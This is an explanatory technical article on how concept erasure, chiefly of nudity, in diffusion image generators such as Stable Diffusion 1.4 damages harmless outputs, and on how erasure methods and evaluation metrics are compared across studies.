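# Why erasing unsafe concepts from image generators damages harmless images

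## How a concept is erased from an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the internet, from which the models learn to produce nudity, gore and the styles of living artists. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces one chosen concept, the target concept. Erasure usually makes the model worse at drawing other concepts too, and this unintended loss is called collateral damage. For example, erasing one breed of dog tends to make the model draw related breeds worse, and erasing nudity may spoil pictures of clothed people.

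Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. It is much less capable than 2026 image generators, but it is small, and researchers have published results on it for most erasure methods.

### From noise to picture

The network at the centre of a diffusion model predicts the noise in a noisy image. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to an image and adjusts the network's weights to bring its prediction closer to the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, often about fifty times, until a clean image remains.

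Rombach and colleagues made the process much cheaper in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) by moving it out of pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. All the denoising happens on this grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. The training loss is

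$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent with noise at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$.

The encoded prompt comes from a second network, the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the one from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) notes, and outputs one vector for each. Vectors for related words tend to lie close together, which helps the generator handle unfamiliar combinations of words but also causes much of the trouble with erasure.

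The words reach the picture through the cross-attention layers of the denoising network, which is a U-Net (it shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again). Each position in the grid supplies a query vector. Each token supplies a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the token's vector by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Then

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

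where $d$ is the length of the keys. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each position's query fits each token's key, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the key governs where in the picture a word acts and the value governs what it adds there. Each layer has only one $W_K$ and one $W_V$, and every word of every prompt goes through them. No row or column belongs to nudity alone.

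Next, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function that passes or damps each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the layer's neurons. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that an erasure method called ConceptPrune builds on the observation that some neurons specialise in particular concepts.

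The U-Net also has self-attention layers, in which positions of the image exchange information with one another without using the prompt directly. These layers matter for erasure too. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, made from different prompts, and traced which layers contributed to the car. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word "car" being in the prompt, while self-attention contributed either way. So the cross-attention layers hold only some of what the model has learned about how a car looks.

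One more step happens at generation time. The program runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The scale $\alpha$ is greater than one (7.5 is a common choice), and larger values make the picture follow the prompt more closely.

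The newer generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, so an edit to the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no exact counterpart in these models.

### Why developers edit the model

The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored any image it classified as unsafe. The code and weights were public, so users switched the filter off, which took five seconds according to one tutorial from August 2022. People who run a model on their own machines can also remove a filter on prompts, so such a filter works only on a hosted service, where the developer controls the software around the model.

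Retraining on cleaned data avoids this but takes a lot of computing power. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and users reported that image quality may have suffered. Version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Kumari and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a developer cannot retrain from scratch every time an artist asks for a style to be removed.

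Editing the trained weights takes little compute by comparison, and every copy of the model includes the edit. Commercial developers now do something similar. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, describes its process in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company filters its training data and then fine-tunes in several rounds to suppress certain concepts before it releases the weights, because nobody can recall every copy of a public model afterwards. It reports that the mitigations after training cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints, but it gives no before-and-after figure for harmless prompts.

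Erased concepts can be brought back. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists a series of attacks that do this, some by searching for an input vector that still produces the concept and others by rewording the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the model's weights, but later attacks have shown otherwise. Erasure still takes more effort to bypass than a removable filter.

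### The ESD recipe

Later papers most often start from or compare against Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota and colleagues. It needs no images, only the name of the concept to erase. It uses two copies of the model, a frozen one with weights $\theta^*$ and one under training with weights $\theta$. Each training step goes like this.

1. The copy under training partly denoises some random noise with the target's name $c$ as its prompt, which gives a half-finished image $x_t$.
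2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, with the prompt $c$ (call the result $p_c$) and with an empty prompt ($p_0$). The difference, $d = p_c - p_0$, is what the target's name adds to the prediction.
3. The program subtracts that difference, times a strength $\eta$, from the prediction for the empty prompt.
4. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the edited model's prediction for $c$ moves towards the result.

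Written as a loss, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - (p_0 - \eta\, d)\,\big\|_2^2$$

A thousand such steps, with one image at a time, complete the erasure.

Gandikota and colleagues derived the goal in step 3 from a desired probability distribution. They wanted the edited model to produce an image $x$ with probability proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$, so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the target. Taking the logarithm, replacing $P(c|x)$ by Bayes' rule, and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives $\nabla\log P(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log P(x|c) - \nabla\log P(x)]$. In a diffusion model, these gradients equal the noise predictions up to a common factor, so substituting the predictions gives the goal.

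It is guidance with the sign reversed, and ordinary guidance then amplifies it. Suppose a user types the target's name at $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\eta = 1$. If the edited model's prediction for an empty prompt has not changed, guidance pushes the output away from the target by 7.5 times the difference, instead of towards it by the same amount, as the original model did.

The choice of which weights to train affects how far the erasure spreads. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect stays mostly tied to the target's name. ESD-u trains everything in the U-Net except cross-attention, and its effect is global. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' pictures also lost some of their style, while ESD-x interfered only slightly. They still chose ESD-u for nudity because of leakage, where the target appears although the prompt does not name it. An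 erasure tied to the word "nudity" would miss such cases. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that erasing nudity requires training outside cross-attention, and suggests that the reversed guidance itself may be a poor training goal. The disagreement matters because ESD-u does more damage to harmless images than ESD-x.

This procedure does not carry over directly to current models. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, a related training scheme with a different noise schedule, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) says the original ESD procedure is incompatible with this scheme. Methods built for flow matching, such as *FlowErase-RL*, came later.

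### What the retain term covers

Nothing in the ESD loss depends on what the model does with any other prompt. *CRCE* (2025) names this as the method's key limitation. The usual remedy is a second term, which gives the general form of most erasure objectives:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_r)\|_2^2}_{\text{erase}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{c \in R}\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)\|_2^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

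Here $c_e$ is the target and $c_r$ is the replacement concept, which the edited model should draw when someone requests the target. Papers also call the replacement the anchor or, confusingly, the target. For ESD with $\eta = 0$, the replacement would be the empty prompt. $R$ is the retain set, the concepts on which the edited model should match the original, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for a mismatch on them.

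The sum runs only over $R$, so a concept outside the list can change completely without adding to the loss. Ideally $R$ would contain every concept except the target, but Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, point out that this would take far too much computation, so methods commonly use a single neutral prompt instead, such as "a photo" or an empty string. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the standard objective with one neutral concept in the retain term. However, neutral prompts need little protection, because erasure hardly affects them. In the 2024 experiments, removing nudity barely changed how well pictures matched "a photo", while pictures for "women" and "person" matched noticeably worse.

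A single matrix is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an edit adds to $W_V$ the smallest matrix $\Delta$ that leaves the output for the listed concept $r$ unchanged ($\Delta r = 0$) and shifts the output for the target $e$ by $\delta$ ($\Delta e = \delta$). Let an unlisted concept have the text vector $n = a\,e + b\,r + u$, with $u$ at right angles to both $e$ and $r$. The smallest $\Delta$ gives $\Delta u = 0$, so the output for $n$ shifts by $a\delta$. A neighbour concept (a harmless one close to the target) with $a = 0.6$ therefore gets 60 percent of the shift meant for the target, even though the output for $r$ does not change. Real networks have many layers and are not linear, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why the choice of listed concepts matters so much.

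Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, describe concept erasure as assuming that a model stores concepts at least partly separately, so that a method can suppress one without affecting the rest. Bui, Vuong and colleagues reject this assumption, holding that concepts are thoroughly entangled in the weights and that no part of the network serves only one. If they are right, a retain list can shift or reduce the damage, but it may be impossible to erase a concept without harming others.

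In practice, the lists of concepts to preserve are rather improvised. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* reports that ChatGPT suggested the concepts preserved by Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a widely used method. The weights given to erasing and preserving also vary. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares methods using equal weights for UCE, but a preserve weight of 0.1 and an erase weight of 1.0 for RECE, a related method.

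### Three families of methods

Kim and Qi sort erasure methods by how they remove a concept. Fine-tuning methods, such as ESD, adjust weights over many small training steps. Closed-form methods solve a least-squares problem to compute the new weights in one step, usually those of the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Closed-form methods are fast and scale well. EMCID, for example, can make more than a thousand edits at once.

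The remaining family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term to the guidance formula that steers the image away from unsafe content at every denoising step. Other methods change the prompt's vectors or the activations, which are the numbers a layer outputs for a given input. A developer can turn such an intervention up, down or off for each request, which is useful on a hosted service. If the weights are public, users can remove the intervention as easily as they can remove a filter.

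### Measuring erasure and damage

To test whether nudity has been erased, researchers usually generate an image for each of the 4,703 user-written prompts in I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) and count the exposed body parts detected by a program called NudeNet. ESD-u reduced the count on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 796 to 134. Gandikota and colleagues checked by hand and found that NudeNet raises too many false alarms for male genitalia. A low count also doesn't show that a model can still draw clothed people, because unrecognizable images don't set off the detector either.

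So researchers need a measure of what remains, and most use captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with descriptions that people wrote. They generate images for, typically, 30,000 of these captions and compute two numbers. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption, as the similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to the two; higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the program then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set:

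$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike, so its meaning depends on the reference set. With real COCO photographs as the reference, FID measures realism, and an edited model can score better than the original while producing quite different images. These scores are not comparable with those that use the original model's own images as the reference, which measure change. FID also depends on sample size, because it uses a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries, which a few thousand images estimate poorly. The error raises FID on average, so even two batches from the same model typically score above zero, and the score falls as the batches grow. Scores from 5,000 images therefore should not be compared with scores from 30,000. Results vary even between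 nominally identical tests. Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting has an FID of 16.90 in its own paper and 18.71 in tests by Gandikota and colleagues, and at its maximum setting the figures are 18.76 and 25.29.

Gandikota and colleagues also ran a third kind of test on their nudity-erased models. They generated pictures of ten object classes, such as golf balls and churches, and checked whether a classifier still recognised them. Put side by side, their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 look like this:

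| Model | Reduction in nudity detections | Loss of object accuracy | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 14.50 | 0.1592 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | 83% | 7% | 13.68 | 0.1585 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | 88% | 14% | 17.27 | 0.1586 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 10$ | 92% | 34% | not reported | not reported |

At $\eta = 1$ the edited model has a better FID than the original, although its object accuracy has dropped by 7 percent. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the FID improved because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that doesn't generate it produces images closer to the reference photographs. The CLIP score is even less informative. It hardly changes between $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, although the loss in object accuracy doubles, and real photographs score lower (0.1561) than any of the generated sets.

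Averaging explains much of this. If an erasure wipes out a concept that occurs in 30 of the 30,000 captions, and the CLIP score of those images falls from 0.16 to 0.10, the overall average falls by 0.00006, less than a tenth of the gap between the original model and ESD-u in the table. Kim and Qi therefore ask for benchmarks that measure one concept at a time, and later studies test the specific concepts most closely related to the target.

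Even a coarse test by class shows damage that the COCO averages miss. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase each of the ten object classes in turn and measured the classifier's accuracy on the other nine. On average, it fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. The worst case was the French horn. Erasing it lowered accuracy on the other classes, which included chain saws, petrol pumps and a species of fish, from 75.8 to 49.4 percent.

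## Erasing nudity and the effect on ordinary pictures of people

Objects such as French horns and petrol pumps are absent from most photographs. Nudity is a state of a person, so an image that shows it also shows a body, skin and usually a face. A model can hardly learn nudity separately from these, and an edit to erase it may also change how the model represents "person" and "woman".

### Nudity and people in the training images

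Harmless words also appear with nude pictures in the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which introduced the guidance method of that name, includes a search of LAION-2B-en, the collection of captioned images on which Stable Diffusion was first trained. For each country, the researchers retrieved the 100 images closest to a caption combining the country's name with the word "body". On average, 22 percent of these images showed nudity, and for Japan more than 90 percent did.

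Developers ran into the same overlap when they filtered training data. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, examined only images. The company then compared how often words such as "woman" and "parent" appeared in the captions before and after filtering, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. "Woman" became 14 percent rarer and "man" 6 percent, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for the next version, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists bias against generating women as one reason. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the company's adult-content filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data for Stable Diffusion 2, and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. In these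 cases, the developers removed many images of people just by filtering out nude ones, without editing any model's weights.

The overlap carries over into the trained model. In the previous section's one-matrix example, "person" probably has a large component along "nudity" and so takes a large share of the shift. The position of nudity in the encoded prompt adds to the problem. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the value vectors of some tokens to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked at what disappeared from the picture. Zeroing the words that described the subject was enough to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy, but zeroing the end-of-text tokens worked better for nudity. CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so these last tokens collect the meaning of the whole prompt. An edit that removes nudity there can also affect whatever else the prompt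 describes.

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes nudity as deeply entangled with human structure in two newer video generators as well. On one of them, Wan2.2-5B, the nudity rate was still 55.5 percent with a negative prompt (a description of what to avoid) and 11.1 percent with the best method.

### ReCARE and the concepts that accompany nudity

If people disappear because they accompany nudity, the list of concepts to preserve should include them, but it is hard to choose the right words. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested different lists with an existing erasure method called STEREO, then ran a person detector on the pictures it made for the prompt "A person". The detection rate was 0.44 with the labels of ImageNet, a standard set of object classes, and 0.68 with a list of harmless concepts that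 accompany nudity, suggested by GPT-5. Preserving the word "person" gave 0.64, while preserving "figure" gave 0.92. It isn't obvious why "figure" protects people better than "person".

People also disagree about what belongs on such a list. Kim and colleagues call some of GPT-5's suggestions irrelevant, including "yoga". *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) treats yoga and showering as harmless scenes that a model should still be able to generate after erasure, although its evidence is a set of sample pictures.

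Kim and colleagues' own method, ReCARE, builds the list from images:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes 500 pictures from the prompt "A photo of a nude person".
2. CLIP compares each picture with every word in its vocabulary. The program keeps the 50 best matches for each picture and then the 100 words that occur most often overall.
3. The program sorts these words into six clusters and computes for each word
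$$r(e_t) = \|e_t(I - e_c e_c^\top)\|_2$$
where $e_t$ is the word's text vector and $e_c$ is the vector for the target. This is the length of the part of $e_t$ at right angles to the target. The program discards the cluster with the smallest average, which holds near-synonyms such as "naked", and the one with the largest, which holds unrelated words.
4. A second filter removes words in the remaining clusters that still lean towards the target, such as "stripped" and "body".

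Between 40 and 70 words remain. For nudity, these include "person", "woman", "figure", "lady", "girl" and "mannequin". The loss of "body" is awkward because many harmless prompts use the word.

Training then follows the general formula from the previous section, with a retain set of prompts built from the list, such as "A photo of a woman". For the erase term, the program first searches for text vectors that still produce nudity after a partial erasure. It then trains the model to respond to these vectors, and to the word "nudity", with the original model's prediction for the listed words minus the direction of nudity. The replacement concept is therefore something like a person without the nudity, whereas ESD starts from an empty prompt. The procedure takes about 28 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

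To measure what survives, Kim and colleagues introduced the CARE score. The edited model draws portraits from prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait", and CLIP compares each picture with the word "person" and 80 object names from COCO. The score is the share of pictures for which "person" fits best:

$$\text{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{CLIP}(x_s,w^*) = \max_{w\in\{w^*\}\cup O}\text{CLIP}(x_s,w)\right]$$

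Here $x_s$ is one of the $S$ pictures, $w^*$ is the word being tested and $O$ is the set of object names. The unedited model scores 0.97 and ReCARE 0.94. AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training to resist attempts to bring the concept back, scores 0.36, and STEREO scores 0.11. Human annotators still found figures in STEREO's pictures, but the figures were degraded and barely recognisable.

ReCARE was trained to preserve the word used for this score, as well as nine other words on which it scores at least 0.91. A harmless word that the filters removed, such as "body", would be a harder test. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight of the retain term from 0.5 to 1.5 in equal steps, the score went from 0.88 to 0.85, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.82, so differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little.

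When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, another model that matches images to text, AdvUnlearn moved from second-worst to first, with a score of 0.80, although they wrote that the order of the methods stayed the same. The SigLIP version is probably the faulty one, because the unedited model scored only 0.47 under it and can certainly draw people. The CLIP version agrees well with counts by human annotators (a correlation of 0.905).

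Kim and colleagues also combine resistance to attack, CLIP score and CARE score into one number, and ReCARE scores highest at 0.76. Several of the other reported scores don't match the paper's formula, though ReCARE still ranks first when they are recalculated. The formula gives 0.67 rather than the reported 0.30 for SPM (a method that adds a small trained component for each concept), and 0.39 rather than 0.10 for MACE (a method designed for erasing many concepts at once).

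### The same methods under other measures

Zhou and colleagues later tested ReCARE and many of the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measuring NudeNet detections and FID. ReCARE had very few detections but one of the higher FIDs. The table shows their figures beside those of Kim and colleagues.

| Method | CARE score for "person" (Kim) | FID (Kim) | NudeNet total (Zhou) | FID (Zhou) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
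| Original | 0.97 | 14.12 | 406 | – |
| SPM | 0.96 | 14.62 | 123 | 19.97 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 12.70 | 67 | 23.67 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 13.85 | 11 | 25.59 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 13.75 | 83 | 17.68 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 14.31 | 56 | 17.57 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 15.53 | 20 | 24.07 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 17.83 | 12 | 25.72 |

ReCARE's FID is better than the original model's in one study and looks poor in the other. The two columns almost certainly use different reference images. Kim and colleagues give the unedited model an FID of 14.12, so they must be comparing with real photographs. Zhou and colleagues give it no FID, which makes sense if its own pictures are the reference. If so, ReCARE's pictures are about as realistic as the original model's but differ a good deal from them. That is a loss for someone who relies on the model's old behaviour, but not for someone who just wants a decent picture of a kitchen.

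Neither of Zhou and colleagues' two measures shows whether a model can still draw people. ReCARE and STEREO are practically tied on both, yet one draws a recognisable person nearly every time and the other almost never does. Even FID against photographs gives only a weak signal, since AdvUnlearn's 15.53 is close to the original model's 14.12. This may be partly because COCO captions tend to use words like "man" or "woman", and AdvUnlearn scores 0.86 for "woman" but 0.20 for "human".

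Detection counts also vary with the settings. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 exposed body parts, Kim and colleagues 209, and Zhou and colleagues 406, while *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234. Kim and colleagues set a higher confidence threshold for the detector than Zhou and colleagues (0.75 against 0.6) and counted fewer body parts. Zhou and colleagues include armpits, bellies and feet. ReCARE reduced the count of exposed feet from 81 to 0, but the pictures may show people with covered feet or no people at all.

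Comparing versions of the same method avoids some of these problems. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure* tests its method at two strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gentler version leaves 224 exposed regions with an FID of 27.33, and the stronger one leaves 180 with an FID of 29.64. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which removes the target's direction from the value vectors during generation, has a similar tradeoff. The earlier version leaves 95 detections with an FID of 11.10, and the new one leaves 26 with an FID of 17.23.

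The new version also works on newer generators, but less well. It cuts nudity detections from 351 to 60 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 460 to 146 on FLUX. EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method for this type of model, leaves fewer detections (40 and 126) but changes the other pictures more.

### Colours, positions and counts

Erasing nudity can also spoil pictures with nobody in them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that scores whether a picture combines things as described in the prompt, including attribute binding (the right colour or texture on the right object), spatial relations and counting.

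They also tested prompts much closer to the erased concept. They had ChatGPT remove the nudity from the 200 I2P prompts most relevant to it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A model that answers questions about images then scored how well each picture fitted its rewritten prompt. Percentages in the table's middle columns are changes from the original model.

| Method | Nudity erased | Colour | 2D position | Counting | Rewritten prompts | FID on COCO |
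|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | −3.2% | +7.2% | −0.2% | −2.9% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26.2% | −52.5% | −20.2% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −27.2% | −26.3% | −9.7% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.6% | −21.6% | −4.1% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −1.7% | −31.2% | +1.4% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −52.0% | −55.5% | −49.8% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
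| SalUn | 100% | −66.1% | −75.8% | −51.0% | −74.4% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −97.1% | −100% | −90.4% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn's FID is within one point of the original model's, but its score on the rewritten prompts falls by almost two thirds. Its pictures still resemble photographs as a group, but many no longer show what the prompt describes. When a prompt names several things, AdvUnlearn often leaves out the first. SalUn, which concentrates its training on the weights that matter most for forgetting, tends to produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls.

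On a second benchmark, GenEval, ESD draws single objects almost as well as the original model (down 2.4 percent) but does much worse with two objects (down 31.7 percent) and with counting (down 25.6 percent). AdvUnlearn improves slightly on single objects but loses 43.2 percent on pairs. A test with only one object per prompt would miss most of this damage, which may be why another study, covered in the next section, found that erasing nudity barely affected objects.

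Some of the large percentage drops represent small changes. The unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, places objects correctly in only 3.3 percent of GenEval's position pictures, so UCE's 38.5 percent relative drop there amounts to about one picture in eighty. The colour and counting scores start higher, so the losses there are harder to dismiss.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between concepts in the cross-attention layers, but they measure only outputs and don't test this explanation.

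The study also describes a consistent trade-off between erasure and these abilities, but its results only partly support this. ACE erased nudity on 99.5 percent of the prompts, yet its average score matched the original model's on T2I-CompBench++ and was 1.5 percent higher on GenEval. MACE did far more damage to these abilities even though it erased less. Strong erasure on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't have to ruin composition in general, although ACE still lost 31.2 percent on 2D positions and 14.7 percent on the rewritten prompts. The study didn't test prompts designed to defeat the erasure, and ACE may do worse on those.

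### Counting pictures without a person

The usual tests measure image quality only on harmless captions, not on risky prompts. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, filled this gap with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It puts each picture into one of four classes: no human figure, a fully covered person, a partly exposed person, or full nudity. Swimwear counts as partly exposed. The safety rate is the share of pictures that show a fully covered or partly exposed person, so a picture without a person doesn't count as a success.

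They ran NudeNet on the same pictures. These are their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that rewrites prompts to bring an erased concept back.

| Method | Full nudity | No person | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 3.8% | 63.3% |
| UCE | 49.4% | 3.8% | 53.2% |
| ESD | 13.9% | 7.6% | 35.4% |
| SAFREE | 11.4% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% |
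| EBSG | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.4% |

NudeNet flags as many pictures from RECE as from SAFREE, a method that adjusts the prompt's vectors while the model runs. But 36 of RECE's 79 pictures contain no person, compared with four of SAFREE's. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts, so it doesn't flag a brick wall, a field of noise or a well-drawn person in a coat. If researchers choose between methods by this count alone, they may pick one that scores well because it can no longer draw people.

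False alarms have the same effect. *VisualErase* (2026) lists male torsos, fully covered people, armour and puppets among the things that can trigger NudeNet. A method that stops drawing people altogether avoids these flags, while one that draws them clothed still gets some. EBSG, Kil and colleagues' own method, may be an example of the second kind. NudeNet flags more of EBSG's pictures than of SAFREE's, although Qwen3-VL finds far less full nudity in EBSG's.

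EBSG checks at each denoising step whether the picture is heading towards nudity, finds the regions involved, and steers only those regions away from "naked body" and towards "clothed person". The replacement concept includes a person, which probably helps to keep one in the picture. Similarly, *Empty SPACE* (2026) found that its method worked better on SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, when it replaced "nude woman" with "woman with clothes" than when it targeted the general word "nudity". EBSG takes 5.3 times as long as the unprotected model to generate a picture.

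People also disappear more often as a method gets stronger. On 151 prompts from another attack, P4D, Safe Latent Diffusion at its weakest setting produced full nudity in 74.2 percent of pictures and no person in 0.7 percent. At its strongest setting, full nudity fell to 25.8 percent and pictures without a person rose to 6.6 percent. When Kil and colleagues removed a built-in limit on the method's strength and raised the strength far beyond normal use, the share of pictures without relevant content reached 85 percent.

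The no-person class is the most dependable part of the measure. Kil and colleagues compared the model's labels with the majority votes of 20 annotators on 328 pictures, covering nudity and seven other kinds of harm. The model correctly labeled 79 of the 83 pictures that the annotators judged to have no relevant content, and it never applied that label wrongly. Its label for full violations was much less reliable: the annotators agreed with only 32 of the 85 pictures given that label.

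However, when Kil and colleagues inspected every picture without a person in a follow-up test of EBSG, they found coherent scenes that didn't match the prompt. A company might be happy with an empty beach in response to a request for nudity. The measure also gives full credit for any clothed person, even if the rest of the requested scene is missing. So it works best alongside a test on harmless prompts, such as the CARE score or the rewritten prompts of Komaei Koma and colleagues.

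By the same measure, this problem is rare on Stable Diffusion 3. For 60 sexual prompts from I2P, no more than 5 percent of pictures lacked a person under any method. With RECE the figure was 1.7 percent, the same as for the unedited model. These prompts are milder than Ring-A-Bell's, so the newer model may be only part of the reason. On FLUX, Kil and colleagues tested only EBSG, and every picture generated with it for these prompts contained a person.

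## Erasing one dog breed and the effect on other concepts

It is hard to say which concepts are closely related to nudity, so it is also hard to say how far the damage from erasing it spreads. Dog breeds and vehicles are easier to study because an ordinary image classifier can tell one breed or vehicle from another. In 2025, Bui and colleagues erased these concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time and measured the effect on all the others.

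### The NetFive test

Their test set, NetFive, consists of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups:

- Dogs: English springer, Blenheim spaniel, Border collie, Clumber spaniel, English setter
- Vehicles: garbage truck, ambulance, fire engine, moving van, school bus
- Instruments: French horn, bassoon, oboe, saxophone, trombone
- Buildings: church, bell cote, dome, library, monastery
- Equipment: cassette player, loudspeaker, Polaroid camera, projector, typewriter keyboard

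To build each group, the researchers had the unedited model draw the first concept 500 times and ran the pictures through ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They then picked four other classes that appeared among its ten best guesses. Those guesses included Clumber spaniel for 315 of the springer pictures and Border collie for 39. Some groups are much looser. For example, "projector" was among the guesses for only 9 of the 500 cassette player pictures.

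The detection score $G(c)$ is the share of 500 pictures of concept $c$ for which the classifier has $c$ among its five best guesses. The impact of erasing concept $e$ on concept $c$ is the score before erasure minus the score after it:

$$\Delta(e,c) = G_0(c) - G_e(c)$$

Allowing five guesses avoids penalising the model when the classifier merely confuses two spaniels. It also makes the score less sensitive, since a picture can get noticeably worse and still count.

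### How far the damage spreads

Bui and colleagues first used an empty prompt as the replacement concept. Erasing "English springer" reduced the springer's score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other four breeds. Scores for vehicles and most buildings hardly changed, but those for the bell cote (a small rooftop structure that holds bells) and the oboe fell, although neither is related to dogs.

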